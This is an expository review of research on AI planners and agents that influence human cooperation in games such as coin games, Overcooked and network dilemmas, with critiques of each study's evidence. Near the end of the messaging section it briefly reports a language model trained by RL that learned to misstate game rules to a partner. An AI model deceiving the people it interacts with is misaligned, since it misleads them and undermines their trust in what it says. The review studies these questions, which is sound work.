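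Even so, when people played in groups with the planner trained on these simulated players in 2023, cooperation ended at 77.7%, compared with 42.8% in groups with fixed links. This is indirect evidence for the formula. The simulated players were realistic enough to train a useful planner, but they may not have predicted people accurately. The researchers trained the planner 30 times and got similar strategies, but every run used the same kind of simulated player, so the similarity would not reveal a mistake in the formula.

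Human data seem to have been useful here because people continued to cooperate under this planner even though defectors earned, on average, at least as much as cooperators. Simulated players that copied whatever earned more would have drifted towards defection, and a planner trained on them would probably have found a different strategy.

### Human-like players against rational ones

Koster and colleagues tested the value of human data directly in 2022. They trained a second planner for the coin game in the same way as the first, but replaced the virtual players with "rational" ones that learn to maximise their own earnings. Each rational player has a generosity level g and contributes

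contribution = starting coins ÷ (1 + e^(−g)).

After each round, the player works out how a small change in g would have altered its earnings, assuming the others' contributions stayed the same. It then moves g in the direction that would have earned it more. Under an equal split, a player loses 0.6 coins for every coin it contributes. A player with 10 coins and a g of 0 contributes 5 coins at first. With a learning rate of 1, which is low for these simulations, it contributes only 1.8 coins in the next round.

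The researchers had 736 new people play under both planners' rules and vote for one. Of these, 421 (57.2%) preferred the rule trained on human-like players. In groups where everyone started with the same number of coins, 71 of 148 people (48%) preferred it, which is not reliably different from an even split. In groups with unequal starting coins, 350 of 588 (60%) did.

In those unequal groups, the planner trained on rational players had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. But the richest player, who had the most to contribute, soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out, including the poorer players the rule favoured.

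The experiment supports using human data when players start with unequal coins. When they start with equal coins, 148 votes are too few to rule out a modest preference for either planner. Both planners were also trained with the voting formula derived from people, so even the "rational" planner relied on some human data, and the experiment tests only the choice of how to model simulated players' contributions.

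The "rational" players here are also all of one kind. They consider a single round at a time, like an RL agent with γ = 0, and differ only in their learning rate and initial generosity. A more varied set of artificial players might have narrowed the gap, as variety did in Overcooked, but the experiment did not include one.

### How a simulation can mislead a planner

A network can predict each next choice well and still produce unrealistic games. During training, it predicts from what people did, but in a simulated game it responds to its own earlier choices and those of its copies. One error therefore changes the situation that every later choice responds to. If each round had a 5% chance of taking the game into a situation unlike any in the records, the chance of avoiding this for 40 rounds would be 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. So 87% of 40-round games would reach an unfamiliar situation, compared with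 40% of ten-round games.

Some of these departures will be harmless, but small errors can compound. In the flower game, suppose the planner always offers the whole pool and people return five-sevenths of it, or 71.4%. The pool then stays at 200. If the virtual players return 70%, the pool shrinks by 2% per round and holds 89 flowers after 40 rounds. An equal error in the other direction would leave the pool at 200, its maximum.

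The planner's training also favours policies that the simulation overrates. Suppose that a hundred rules would each earn a real group 100 coins, but the simulation's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking rule will then appear to earn about 125 coins. RL searches far more widely than this and shifts the planner towards whatever scores well, whether the score reflects human behaviour or a mistake in the model. For example, if virtual players, unlike real people, returned everything after ten rounds without an offer, the planner would learn to withhold offers for ten rounds.

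This kind of mistake could have happened in the flower game. The 2025 planner learned to shut players out briefly and then bring them back. Under a strictly proportional split, a player who returns nothing never receives another offer, so games played under that rule gave no examples of how people respond to being let back in. The virtual players had to learn this from the other games, and the planner's success with people suggests they learned it well enough.

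Training a planner on several virtual players makes it harder for the planner to exploit the quirks of any one. But if the players all learned from the same records, they may all be wrong about the same unfamiliar situations. Retraining on games that people played under the planner addresses this more directly, because those games contain the situations the planner creates. The new planner may lead people into other unfamiliar situations, so it needs to be tested too.

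### Language models as participants

Language models have learned from so much human writing that they might be able to stand in for people without new recordings. The most encouraging results come from surveys. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues prompted GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as representative samples of Americans would in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with 476 actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Memory alone is unlikely to explain this, because many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, according to a later version of the paper.

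However, a high correlation does not guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If GPT-4 had predicted every effect to be twice its actual size, the correlation would have been perfect. Responding to a survey is also much easier to simulate than reacting to three other players for 40 rounds.

In *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers gave language models prompts that described different depths of strategic reasoning, then used human data to find the mixture of prompts that best matched how people played a game. Each player in the game asks for between 11 and 20 units and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. In new games, the tuned mixture had 53% to 73% less prediction error than the same approach without special prompts. The method still needs human data, but possibly from only one game in a family of similar ones.

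The evidence from repeated games is worse. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 prompted models in several games, including a public goods game with the same return of 0.4 per coin as the coin game. Eight of 11 models matched people's first-round contributions, but none matched people's contributions at the end. A planner has to learn how its decisions change behaviour over time, so a stand-in that is accurate only in the first round is of little use. Reversing the order of the two possible actions also made one model cooperate 58 percentage points less.

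Another of Bin Tareaf's tests bears directly on training planners. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for refusing, which means a player maximizing points should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. The test compared the models' choices with the point-maximizing choice, not with human behaviour. But a planner works by changing payoffs, and it can't learn much from players that barely respond to those changes.

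All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better. For now, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* seems right to conclude that simulated responses sometimes approximate human behaviour, but unreliably.

Another option is to train a language model further on human data, as was done with Centaur, which was trained on records of psychology experiments and is meant to predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of human thought. This may not matter if a planner keeps people in situations much like those in the records. But if the planner finds a new rule that puts people in situations the records don't cover, a model that captured the reasons for their choices would have a better chance of predicting them.

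Language models are also slow. Fifty million rounds with 16 players would require 800 million decisions to cooperate or defect. Small networks that copy a language model's decisions, like those in the crossing game, could be fast enough to train a planner, but they would also copy the language model's mistakes about people.

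## How an AI partner changes what people do

An agent that plays with people can adapt to what they already do, or it can act to change it. Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes in heavy traffic. If its planner assumes that the driver behind will hold a constant speed, the car may wait for a gap that never opens. The car can open the gap by edging over if its planner predicts that the driver will brake in response. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues designed a planning method for autonomous cars that uses such responses.

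This works well when people respond almost optimally, as drivers who want to avoid a crash usually do. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) focuses on people who don't respond this way, because they lack information or misjudge what their partner is doing. A planner can't work out their responses from the rules of the task, so it has to learn them.

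LILI, a method that Annie Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns to compress a partner's recent behaviour into a few numbers that represent the partner's strategy, and the agent bases its choices on those numbers. Hong and colleagues point out that LILI was trained and tested with scripted partners, which are much simpler than people. The method also needs fresh interactions throughout training and assumes that partners change strategy only between games. Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that could influence people during a game without having practised on them.

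### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

The solution was offline RL, which is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded interactions. The agent learned from recordings of people playing Overcooked with one another, without practising in a simulated kitchen or with virtual players.

Each step of a recording supplies a situation s, the action a that a player took, the reward r, and the situation that followed. From these steps a neural network learns Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

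target = r + γ × (estimated value of the agent's preferred action in the next situation).

Nobody in the recordings may ever have taken that preferred action in that situation, in which case its value is only the network's extrapolation. The agent will favour actions that the network overestimates, just as a planner favours rules that its simulation overestimates. The target then passes the error back to earlier situations. An agent that could play would try the action, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it.

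Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that counters this problem with a penalty. For every recorded step, training minimises

(Q(s, a) − target)² + α × [ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a) ],

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A player in Overcooked has six actions at each step. The table shows the part in square brackets for some invented values.

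| Value of the recorded action | Values of the other five actions | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1 | 1.79 |
| 1 | One is 5, the rest 1 | 4.09 |
| 5 | All 1 | 0.09 |

The penalty is largest when the network assigns an untried action a much higher value than the recorded one. Training therefore lowers the values of untried actions and raises the value of the recorded action. The squared error keeps the recorded action's value from rising far above its target, but untried actions have no target, so nothing stops their values from falling. The finished agent mostly avoids actions that nobody took in similar situations, including any that would have worked.

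### Joining pieces of separate recordings

The penalty applies to single actions, so an agent can still combine familiar actions into a sequence that nobody has played.

Hong and colleagues give an example from a cooking game. In one recording, a player picks up a plate, decides to fetch onions instead, and drops the plate on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate close by, picks it up and uses it to serve soup. Together, the recordings suggest that leaving a plate next to a partner can get the partner to serve, even though nobody in either recording is trying to influence anyone.

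The values show how the agent arrives at this. Suppose that a soup earns a reward of 2 if the partner delivers it, that γ is 0.9, and that the delivery comes three steps after a plate is lying within the partner's reach. Working backwards through the second recording, the situation with the plate in reach is worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46. The first recording shows that putting a plate on the counter produces such a situation one step later. Putting it down is therefore worth 0.9 × 1.46 = 1.31, although the player who did so gained nothing from it. If the agent could deliver the soup itself in the same four steps for a reward of 1, that would be worth only 0.66. (Hong and colleagues trained with γ at 0.99, which gives 1.94 and 1.92 for the two situations.)

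Behavioural cloning can't make this calculation. It would learn that people seldom leave plates near their partners. Copying only the most successful games wouldn't help either, because no single game contains the whole tactic.

The method depends on the network treating situations from different games as alike. Hong and colleagues described each situation with 64 numbers of their own choosing, including the relative positions of the other player and of the nearest plate, onion and pot. Two scenes that differ only in irrelevant details therefore give the network similar inputs.

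However, a match can mislead. The player who picked up the nearby plate may have been about to serve soup anyway, but the agent may still treat the plate's position as the cause. Offline RL can't test this by moving the plate and watching what happens.

For the first test, Hong and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing 20 normal games of 1,200 steps each. In another five games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. The resulting confusion made the recordings more varied. The researchers then recalculated the rewards in all 25 games for two new tasks. A soup was worth double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in the other if it contained only tomatoes.

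The 2023 tests with people compared the offline RL agent with three others. One cloned all the recorded behaviour, and another cloned only the ten games with the highest reward. The third was a Fictitious Co-Play agent, which, unlike the others, had trained in a simulator with a varied set of partners. The offline RL agent earned more reward than all three on both the new tasks and the ordinary one.

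In one of these games, the agent set a plate down near its partner and went to fetch ingredients for the next soup. The partner dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that the recordings contain the parts of this tactic but not the whole sequence.

Newer agents would be a stronger comparison than Fictitious Co-Play. A cook who treats all soups as equal is making a mistake only under the agent's scoring, and a short message about the tomato bonus would probably have changed their behaviour faster than any arrangement of plates. The test shows that an agent can change people's behaviour without words in a game where both players want the same soups delivered.

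### Inferring a partner's strategy

Placing a plate is useful for almost any plan the partner has, but the usefulness of other tactics depends on the plan. If tomato soup is worth double, the agent can stand between its partner and the onions, but this wastes time if the partner was already going for tomatoes. The agent may not be able to tell from the partner's current position which ingredient the partner is going for.

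Hong and colleagues therefore added an encoder, a neural network that looks at the last four situations and summarises the partner's strategy in eight numbers, called z. Because four situations leave room for doubt, the encoder produces a probability distribution over z instead of a single answer. Nobody labels the strategies in advance. The encoder learns to tell them apart because a second network, the decoder, has to predict the partner's next action from z. Training maximises

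ln(probability that the decoder gave to the partner's actual action) − D[ new estimate of z ‖ previous estimate of z ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that Jaques and colleagues used for influence. If the decoder gives the partner's actual action a probability of 0.9, the first term is −0.11. At a probability of 0.25 it is −1.39, so training favours a z that makes the partner predictable. Subtracting D keeps the estimate from jumping at every step, on the assumption that people seldom change their plans that fast.

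The agent then trains by conservative Q-learning as before, with z as an extra input. It can now assign a higher value to blocking the onions when the partner seems to be heading towards them.

For this second test, Hong and colleagues chose two kitchens where players can get in each other's way, and recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in each. One player knew that tomato soup earned double. The other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed players to try to steer their partners, though many of them failed. The failed attempts are still useful for offline RL because they show how different kinds of partner behave.

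The agent with the encoder was compared with four other agents. Two of them, trained by behavioural cloning and by plain offline RL, used no history. The third received the same recent history as the encoder but had no separate training to predict the partner, and the fourth was a version of LILI adapted to work from recordings. With human partners, the agent with the encoder and the one with history alone both did far better than the two without history. The agent with the encoder also did noticeably better than the one with history alone and clearly outscored the adapted LILI.

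In one game, the agent blocked the way to the onions until its partner turned towards the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. Hong and colleagues describe the aim as long-term influence, in which a person who has been blocked several times gives up on onions for the rest of the game. Four situations can show where somebody is walking, but they are hardly enough to tell whether that person has changed their mind for good. The agent may instead have stepped in each time its partner approached the onions, which would have raised the score without any lasting change in the partner.

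### What a test with ten people can show

A higher score could also mean that the agent is a better cook and has not changed its partner's behaviour. To check, Hong and colleagues paired every agent from the second test with a scripted partner that picked up onions whatever the agent did. All the agents scored roughly the same with this partner. The encoder agent's advantage with people must therefore come from something people do that the script does not.

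Influence is the obvious explanation, but the agent may instead be adapting to people. People switch between onions and tomatoes on their own, and an agent that recognises the switch can help more effectively without having caused it. Pairing the agents with a script that changed ingredients on a fixed schedule would have separated the two explanations, because an agent could adapt to the script but not influence it. Counting how often people chose tomatoes with each agent would also have helped.

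Hong and colleagues' other evidence is that pairs earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Some of that increase would occur without any influence from the AI. The pots start empty, so no pair can deliver a soup until somebody has filled one and the soup has cooked. People also get better as they play.

The test was also small. Each agent played 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen, but only ten people took part, or three games per person. One skilled player therefore raises three of the 30 scores, so the games are not 30 independent results.

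Suppose that two agents are equally good and that we count only which of them each person scored higher with. The chance that all ten people favour the same agent is 0.2%. The chance that at least nine do is 2%, and for at least eight it is 11%. So ten people can reveal a difference that shows up in nearly everyone, and the large gap between the agents with and without history may well be of this kind. They cannot establish a modest difference, or one that holds for only some people. (A test that also used the size of each difference could detect somewhat more.)

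Small samples are even worse at revealing unusual reactions. If one person in ten responded to blocking by going for the onions anyway, a sample of ten would miss such people 35% of the time. The same ten people took part in both tests, so the second does not independently confirm the first. They may even have arrived with some idea that tomatoes were valuable.

### An algorithm that announces its intentions

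In a social dilemma, unlike in Overcooked, a player can gain by letting the other down. People therefore have to decide whether to trust their partner, and an agent has to give them a reason to cooperate. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm for repeated two-player games that does this partly by sending messages to its partner. The algorithm uses no human data. It computes a set of strategies from a description of the game and learns which of them to follow from the payoffs it receives during play.

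Their running example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The algorithm looks for possible deals by maximising a weighted sum of the two players' earnings:

ω × (own earnings) + (1 − ω) × (partner's earnings).

With ω at 0.5, the result is mutual cooperation, and each player gets 3. With ω at 0.9, the algorithm gets 5 and the partner gets 0. The algorithm also considers alternating between two such results. Alternating between these two gives the algorithm an average of 4 and the partner 1.5, which is unfair but still better for the partner than the 1 it could secure by always defecting.

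The algorithm keeps five deals, ranging from fair to lopsided, and turns each into two strategies. One plays its part of the deal, and the other also punishes a partner who breaks the deal, until the partner has lost more than it gained. For example, if the deal is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, it earns 5 instead of 3. One round of mutual defection brings its total to 6, the same as two rounds of cooperation, so the punishment lasts a second round, which leaves the partner with 7 instead of 9. Lerer and Peysakhovich's learned tit-for-tat, also from 2018, works in much the same way. Three other strategies, one of them an ordinary RL learner, bring the total to 13.

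To choose among them, the algorithm keeps an aspiration level, a running estimate of what it can hope to earn per round. It considers only strategies that could earn at least that much. After following one for m rounds, it updates the level:

new aspiration = λᵐ × (old aspiration) + (1 − λᵐ) × (average earnings in those rounds),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose that the aspiration starts at 4 and λᵐ is 0.8. Mutual cooperation could earn only 3, so at first the algorithm tries to get the better of its partner. If the partner resists and both earn 1, the aspiration falls to 3.4, and after another failure to 2.92. Mutual cooperation is now good enough. If it succeeds, the aspiration settles near 3, and the algorithm has little reason to abandon the arrangement for something more ambitious.

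In simulated games with copies of itself, the algorithm tried to exploit its partner and turned to fair deals when that failed. Crandall and colleagues compared it with 24 others, including several RL methods, across the full range of two-player games in which each player has two choices. It was the only one near the top on all six of their measures.

It did much worse with people. In an initial study of four games lasting at least 50 rounds, it and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. (The researchers defined mutual cooperation as the outcome given by a standard theory of bargaining, so the term also applied to games other than the prisoner's dilemma.) People playing with other people also failed to cooperate consistently.

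Crandall and colleagues then gave the algorithm a fixed list of messages and called the new version S#. At the start of each round, both players can send messages, which are not binding and don't directly affect payoffs. S# chooses its messages based on the strategy it is following. If the strategy punishes broken deals, S# proposes a deal and threatens to punish its partner for breaking it. It sends praise if the partner keeps the deal. If the partner breaks it, S# complains, announces the punishment, and later announces that it has forgiven the partner.

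S# also uses its partner's messages to choose a strategy. When the partner proposes a deal that could satisfy S#'s aspiration, S# considers only strategies that fit the deal. A partner could abuse this by proposing cooperation every round and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from a partner who doesn't follow through. S# also stops sending messages when its own proposals keep failing.

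In the final study, 66 people played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people were playing with S# or with each other. The 2018 results therefore reflect the effect of messages as much as the algorithm, whose achievement was to use them about as well as people did. The study had no scripted partner that sent the same messages while following one fixed strategy, so it does not show how much S#'s learning contributed.

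Participants' ratings of S# and human partners did not detectably differ for intelligence or for the clarity and usefulness of messages, even though S# sent more threats and hostile messages and people sent more praise. Two copies of S# that could exchange messages cooperated far more consistently than pairs that included a human. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to people often breaking off cooperation that was going well, which nearly always left them worse off, and to many people failing to do what they had said they would do. They estimate that pairs of people who avoided both behaviours would have cooperated almost as much as two copies of S#, assuming nothing else in the games changed.

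Messages can also help when people have to work out the details of a deal for themselves. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. According to the study's preprint, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), an even split within a round earns each player 18 points. If one player gets the best set, that player earns 40 and the other 10, so a pair that alternates who gets the best set averages 25 each. A full plan for a round would be too long to spell out, and an early version of S# said only things like "Let's cooperate". It could not yet respond to people's messages, but it still earned substantially more with people when it sent its own than when it sent none.

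S#'s messages follow from its plans, so it usually does what it says. When a language model composes its own messages, they need not match what it will do. In Piche and colleagues' simulations, a language model trained by RL learned to misstate the rules to a partner that sometimes believed it. Free conversation would let an agent explain a deal that no fixed list of phrases could express, but it would also let the agent mislead people in ways that S# cannot. Hong and colleagues suggest testing whether their findings on influence hold in dialogue.

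### Telling people that their partner is an AI

The people who cooperated with S# could not see that it was a machine, and telling them might have changed their behaviour. By 2019 there was direct evidence that disclosure can have this effect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but lost this advantage when people knew their partners were bots.

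Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested disclosure in groups of three people and a scripted bot, telling participants that the fourth player was either a human or an AI. The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.5, so a contributed token returned 0.375 to the player who gave it. One kind of bot always gave everything, another matched the group's average from the previous round, and a third gave nothing. After each round, players saw only the group's total, not individual contributions.

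The researchers predicted before collecting data that people would contribute less in groups with a player labelled as an AI. They found no sign of this among their 236 participants. Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 with either label. They were an estimated 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label than with the other label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher.

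That interval supports a stronger claim than a finding of no significant difference, which may mean only that a study was too small. Mutzner and colleagues tested for an effect of 5 tokens or more in either direction and ruled it out. They acknowledge that they chose the 5-token limit and added this test after registering their plan.

The group's past behaviour did predict what people gave. Participants contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had given in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each token they themselves had given. The label also made no detectable difference when participants later played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they took to be a member of their group. It did not change how they judged contributions either. On a four-point scale of social acceptability, participants rated giving nothing 1.3 on average and giving half 3.2.

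People responded to the whole group's conduct but not to the label, and the bot's own strategy had no significant effect. If the figure of 0.14 refers to the others' average contribution, as the overall level of giving suggests, a bot that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises that average by 33 tokens and each person's next contribution by less than 5. A single generous player in a group of four has little influence when nobody can see who is being generous. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's RL agent, which also led by example, made only a modest difference in their 2024 simulations.

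The statistical model may also understate both effects. It adjusts for what each person and the others gave in the previous round, and the others' contributions presumably include the bot's. The comparison between bots therefore leaves out any influence a generous bot has by raising the total. The estimate for the label has a similar problem, because an effect in one round becomes part of the previous contributions in the next. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a lasting gap of nearly 9 tokens between the labels would appear in the model as 5. The model also treats members of the same group as independent, although they responded to one another for ten rounds. There were about 80 groups, so the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests.

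Forty-four participants also suspected that the group was not as described. Without them, the estimate moved to about 3 tokens in the direction the researchers had predicted, but it was still far from significant. The study therefore rules out a large effect more convincingly than one of 5 tokens, though none of this shows that the label had an effect.

The contrary evidence comes mostly from games in which people face only machines, or one partner at a time. Mutzner and colleagues cite 2021 work by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, which found that people readily exploit a benevolent AI. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Letting players punish one another raised cooperation with the supposed machines, but closing the gap took both rewards and punishments.

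*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) replaced human opponents in an online repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms that either mimicked people or maximised profit. People's cooperation depended on both the type of opponent and its strategy. Theory gives a threshold for cooperation in such games, much like the value of γ above which cooperation is worthwhile in the coin game. This threshold predicted people's choices better when they faced the profit-maximising AI. People may rely more on calculation and less on habit or goodwill when they expect a machine to do the same.

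Not all the evidence from pairs points this way. Mutzner and colleagues also cite a 2025 prisoner's dilemma experiment that found no significant difference between human and AI partners. But the structure of the games could explain much of the disagreement. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, a player who keeps a token gains 0.625, while the other three players lose 1.125 in total. Two of those three are people, who together lose 0.75. Someone who doesn't care about a machine's earnings therefore still has a reason to contribute. When the only partner is a machine, no other person loses anything, and exploiting it may feel harmless.

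Whether people can see what the AI contributes probably matters too. People in Mutzner and colleagues' groups could not have treated the AI differently, because its contribution was hidden in the total. The researchers limit their claim accordingly and suggest repeating the experiment with individual contributions visible. Their bots were also silent and followed fixed rules. An agent like S#, which makes threats and promises under its own name, would give people much more reason to think about what kind of partner they have.

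## Deciding who interacts with whom

In Mutzner and colleagues' groups of four, everyone paid into the same fund, and one generous bot made little difference. In larger groups, people usually interact with only some of the other members, so an agent can influence them by changing who interacts with whom, without contributing anything itself.

### The network game

McKee and colleagues trained their planner on a game in which each of 16 players either cooperates, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10, or defects and pays nothing.

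A cooperator with six neighbours, five of whom also cooperate, pays 0.30 and receives 0.50, ending the round 0.20 ahead. A defector with only two neighbours, both cooperating, pays nothing and receives 0.20, so the two players earn the same. The cooperator would have kept the full 0.50 by defecting, which makes the game a social dilemma.

The value of a link depends on who is at each end.

| Link between | Each cooperator gains | Each defector gains | Total |
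|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 0.05 | – | 0.10 |
| A cooperator and a defector | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Two defectors | – | 0 | 0 |

A cooperator makes money only if more than half of their neighbours cooperate, while a defector never loses money from a link. Cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector protects the cooperator but lowers the group's total for that round. A planner has to weigh this loss against how the link affects what both players do next.

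### Separating defectors from cooperators

Most earlier work favoured cutting links to defectors. In 2011, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis gave people random opportunities to make and break links, and found that cooperators clustered together and cooperation declined less. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested whether bots could speed this up. The bots followed fixed rules and did not learn.

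Groups of 16 people played the game for 30 rounds, and each person started with $1. In every round, about six of the 120 possible pairs got a chance to make or break a link. In most conditions the researchers added 16 bots, each linked to a different person. Some bots offered their human neighbour an extra chance to make or break a link with somebody else, and the person could decline. The bots always cooperated.

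| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change of link chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The study involved 1,024 people in 64 groups, but each row of the table comes from only eight groups. The groups in the last row also happened to start low. Their cooperation rose about 19 points to 79.4%, which is only about 11 points above the average start of 68.2% across six of the conditions. Even so, offers to drop a defector clearly worked better than the other offers. They also worked when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers the bots had made.

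Good examples alone did not help. Cooperation declined much as usual with bots that always cooperated or played tit-for-tat but left the links alone.

Shirado and Christakis attribute the results to how people respond to their neighbourhood. In their data, people were less likely to cooperate the more neighbours they had, and more likely to cooperate if more of those neighbours did. Suppose three of a person's five neighbours cooperate. Dropping a defector raises the share of cooperators to three of four and makes the neighbourhood smaller. Adding a cooperator raises the share to four of six but makes the neighbourhood larger. If the person making the new link is a defector, the cooperator at the other end also gains a neighbour who gives nothing back.

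In another experiment, with 128 of the participants, a single bot had five links. If a neighbour defected, the bot cut that link and linked itself to a cooperator. If a neighbour cooperated but still had a link to a defector, the bot suggested breaking that link. The bot suggested a new link to another cooperator only if all of a cooperating neighbour's own neighbours cooperated. Cooperation improved substantially compared with groups without a bot. By the end, more than half of the bot's suggestions were for new links to cooperators, which had ruined cooperation when bots suggested them to everyone from the start.

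Theory also suggests that bots need to be numerous if they can't change links. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed bots at random in a fixed network of simulated players who copy successful neighbours. For bots that reward cooperation and withhold help from defectors, cooperation becomes more common than defection in the long run once the bots' share of the network exceeds

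((c/b) × k − 1) ÷ (k − 1),

where c is the cost of cooperating with a neighbour, b the benefit to that neighbour, and k the number of neighbours each player has. In the network game c/b is a half, so with four neighbours each the bots would have to fill a third of the network. The tit-for-tat bots in the 2020 experiment made up less than a fifth of people's initial neighbours. More is not always better either. In the model, cooperation peaks when bots fill a little over half of the network and then falls, because they get between the cooperators and stop them from clustering.

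### A planner that learns whom to link

McKee and colleagues' planner observes the whole network and what each player chose in the previous round. It can recommend making or breaking any link, but players are free to refuse. The researchers did not instruct it to separate anyone.

The planner is a graph neural network, which takes the pattern of links as part of its input. It stores a few numbers for each player, each pair of players and the group. Small neural networks update these numbers in two rounds, each time combining information from connected parts of the graph. Advice about two players can therefore depend on their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. For each pair, the planner outputs a probability of recommending a change. In training, its reward combined the players' capital with a measure of the quality of the recommendations.

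After training with simulated players fitted to human data, the planner advised 13 new groups of people who played for money. Other groups had no advice, random advice or a scripted planner based on the earlier approach. The scripted planner first separated defectors from cooperators, then linked cooperators to each other, and added a few random changes. The 2023 experiment involved 768 people in 48 groups, and cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start.

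| Advice about links | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Planner trained by RL | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the trained planner raised cooperation over the course of the game. Its groups also had high earnings and little inequality.

The trained planner beat this version of clustering, but the experiment doesn't show that it would beat Shirado and Christakis's original bots. Those bots had raised cooperation to 79.4% by separating people from defectors, but cooperation fell under the clustering planner, which was built on the same idea. The original bots played in the games themselves and always cooperated, whereas the clustering planner advised the whole network from outside. Shirado and Christakis's games also lasted twice as long.

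### Conciliation

The trained planner treated pairs of players very differently depending on their last choices.

| Last choices of the pair | Recommended a link if they had none | Recommended breaking an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99% | 3% |
| One cooperated, one defected | 58% | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% | 100% |

The planner's strategy changed during the game, and the middle row shows the average. At first the planner often linked defectors to cooperators. Later it made fewer such links and broke more of them. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions to link with a cooperator in each of the first four rounds and 0.9 in each of the last four.

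These recommendations produced a densely connected core and a looser periphery. Cooperators made up 96.7% of the core, and defectors made up 61.2% of the periphery. At the end, cooperators had about six more links than defectors. Defectors had few neighbours, but nearly all of those neighbours cooperated.

This arrangement spreads the cost of tolerating defectors. A cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns 0.50 a round, and still earns 0.45 if a defector is added. A cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earns 0.05, and adding a defector would reduce that to zero. The planner can also gain from linking a cooperator to a defector even if neither changes their choice, because the link adds 0.05 to the group's total, while a link between two defectors adds nothing. Part of the apparent leniency may therefore come from the planner's reward for capital.

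Offers of links to cooperators had failed badly in 2020, but those bots only ever added links. The trained planner also broke up pairs of defectors, tied cooperators closely together and became stricter as the game went on. (The successful single bot changed in the opposite direction, from breaking links to making them, though it made the new ones between cooperators.)

### Whether punishment explains cooperation

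The usual explanation for the success of clustering is ostracism. Defectors lose their cooperating neighbours, their earnings fall, and they learn that defecting earns them less. Cooperators did gradually come to earn more than defectors in the groups with Shirado and Christakis's link-breaking bots.

Under the trained planner, defectors never earned less than cooperators on average, yet people kept cooperating. McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term gain can only partly explain this, and suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform probably matter too.

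Average earnings don't rule out self-interest, though, because they don't show what a given defector would earn by cooperating. Defectors as a group can have a high average because those who have only just defected may still have many cooperating neighbours. A defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 0.20 a round. Cooperating would cut this to 0.10 for a round, but the planner would then recommend links to nearly every other cooperator, and with eight cooperating neighbours the player would earn 0.40 a round. A player who noticed this pattern would have a selfish reason to cooperate, but it would be to gain new links rather than to avoid losing old ones.

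Another possible explanation is that cooperation spreads from neighbour to neighbour. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports an experiment with people that only partly supports this. When participants had little control over their links, both cooperation and selfishness spread. When they had more control, only selfishness spread, and people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. If that holds under the planner, keeping defectors away from one another may matter more than giving them cooperative neighbours to imitate. But Shirado and Christakis found that cooperating neighbours made a difference in a changing network, so the question remains open.

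### A simpler version of the strategy

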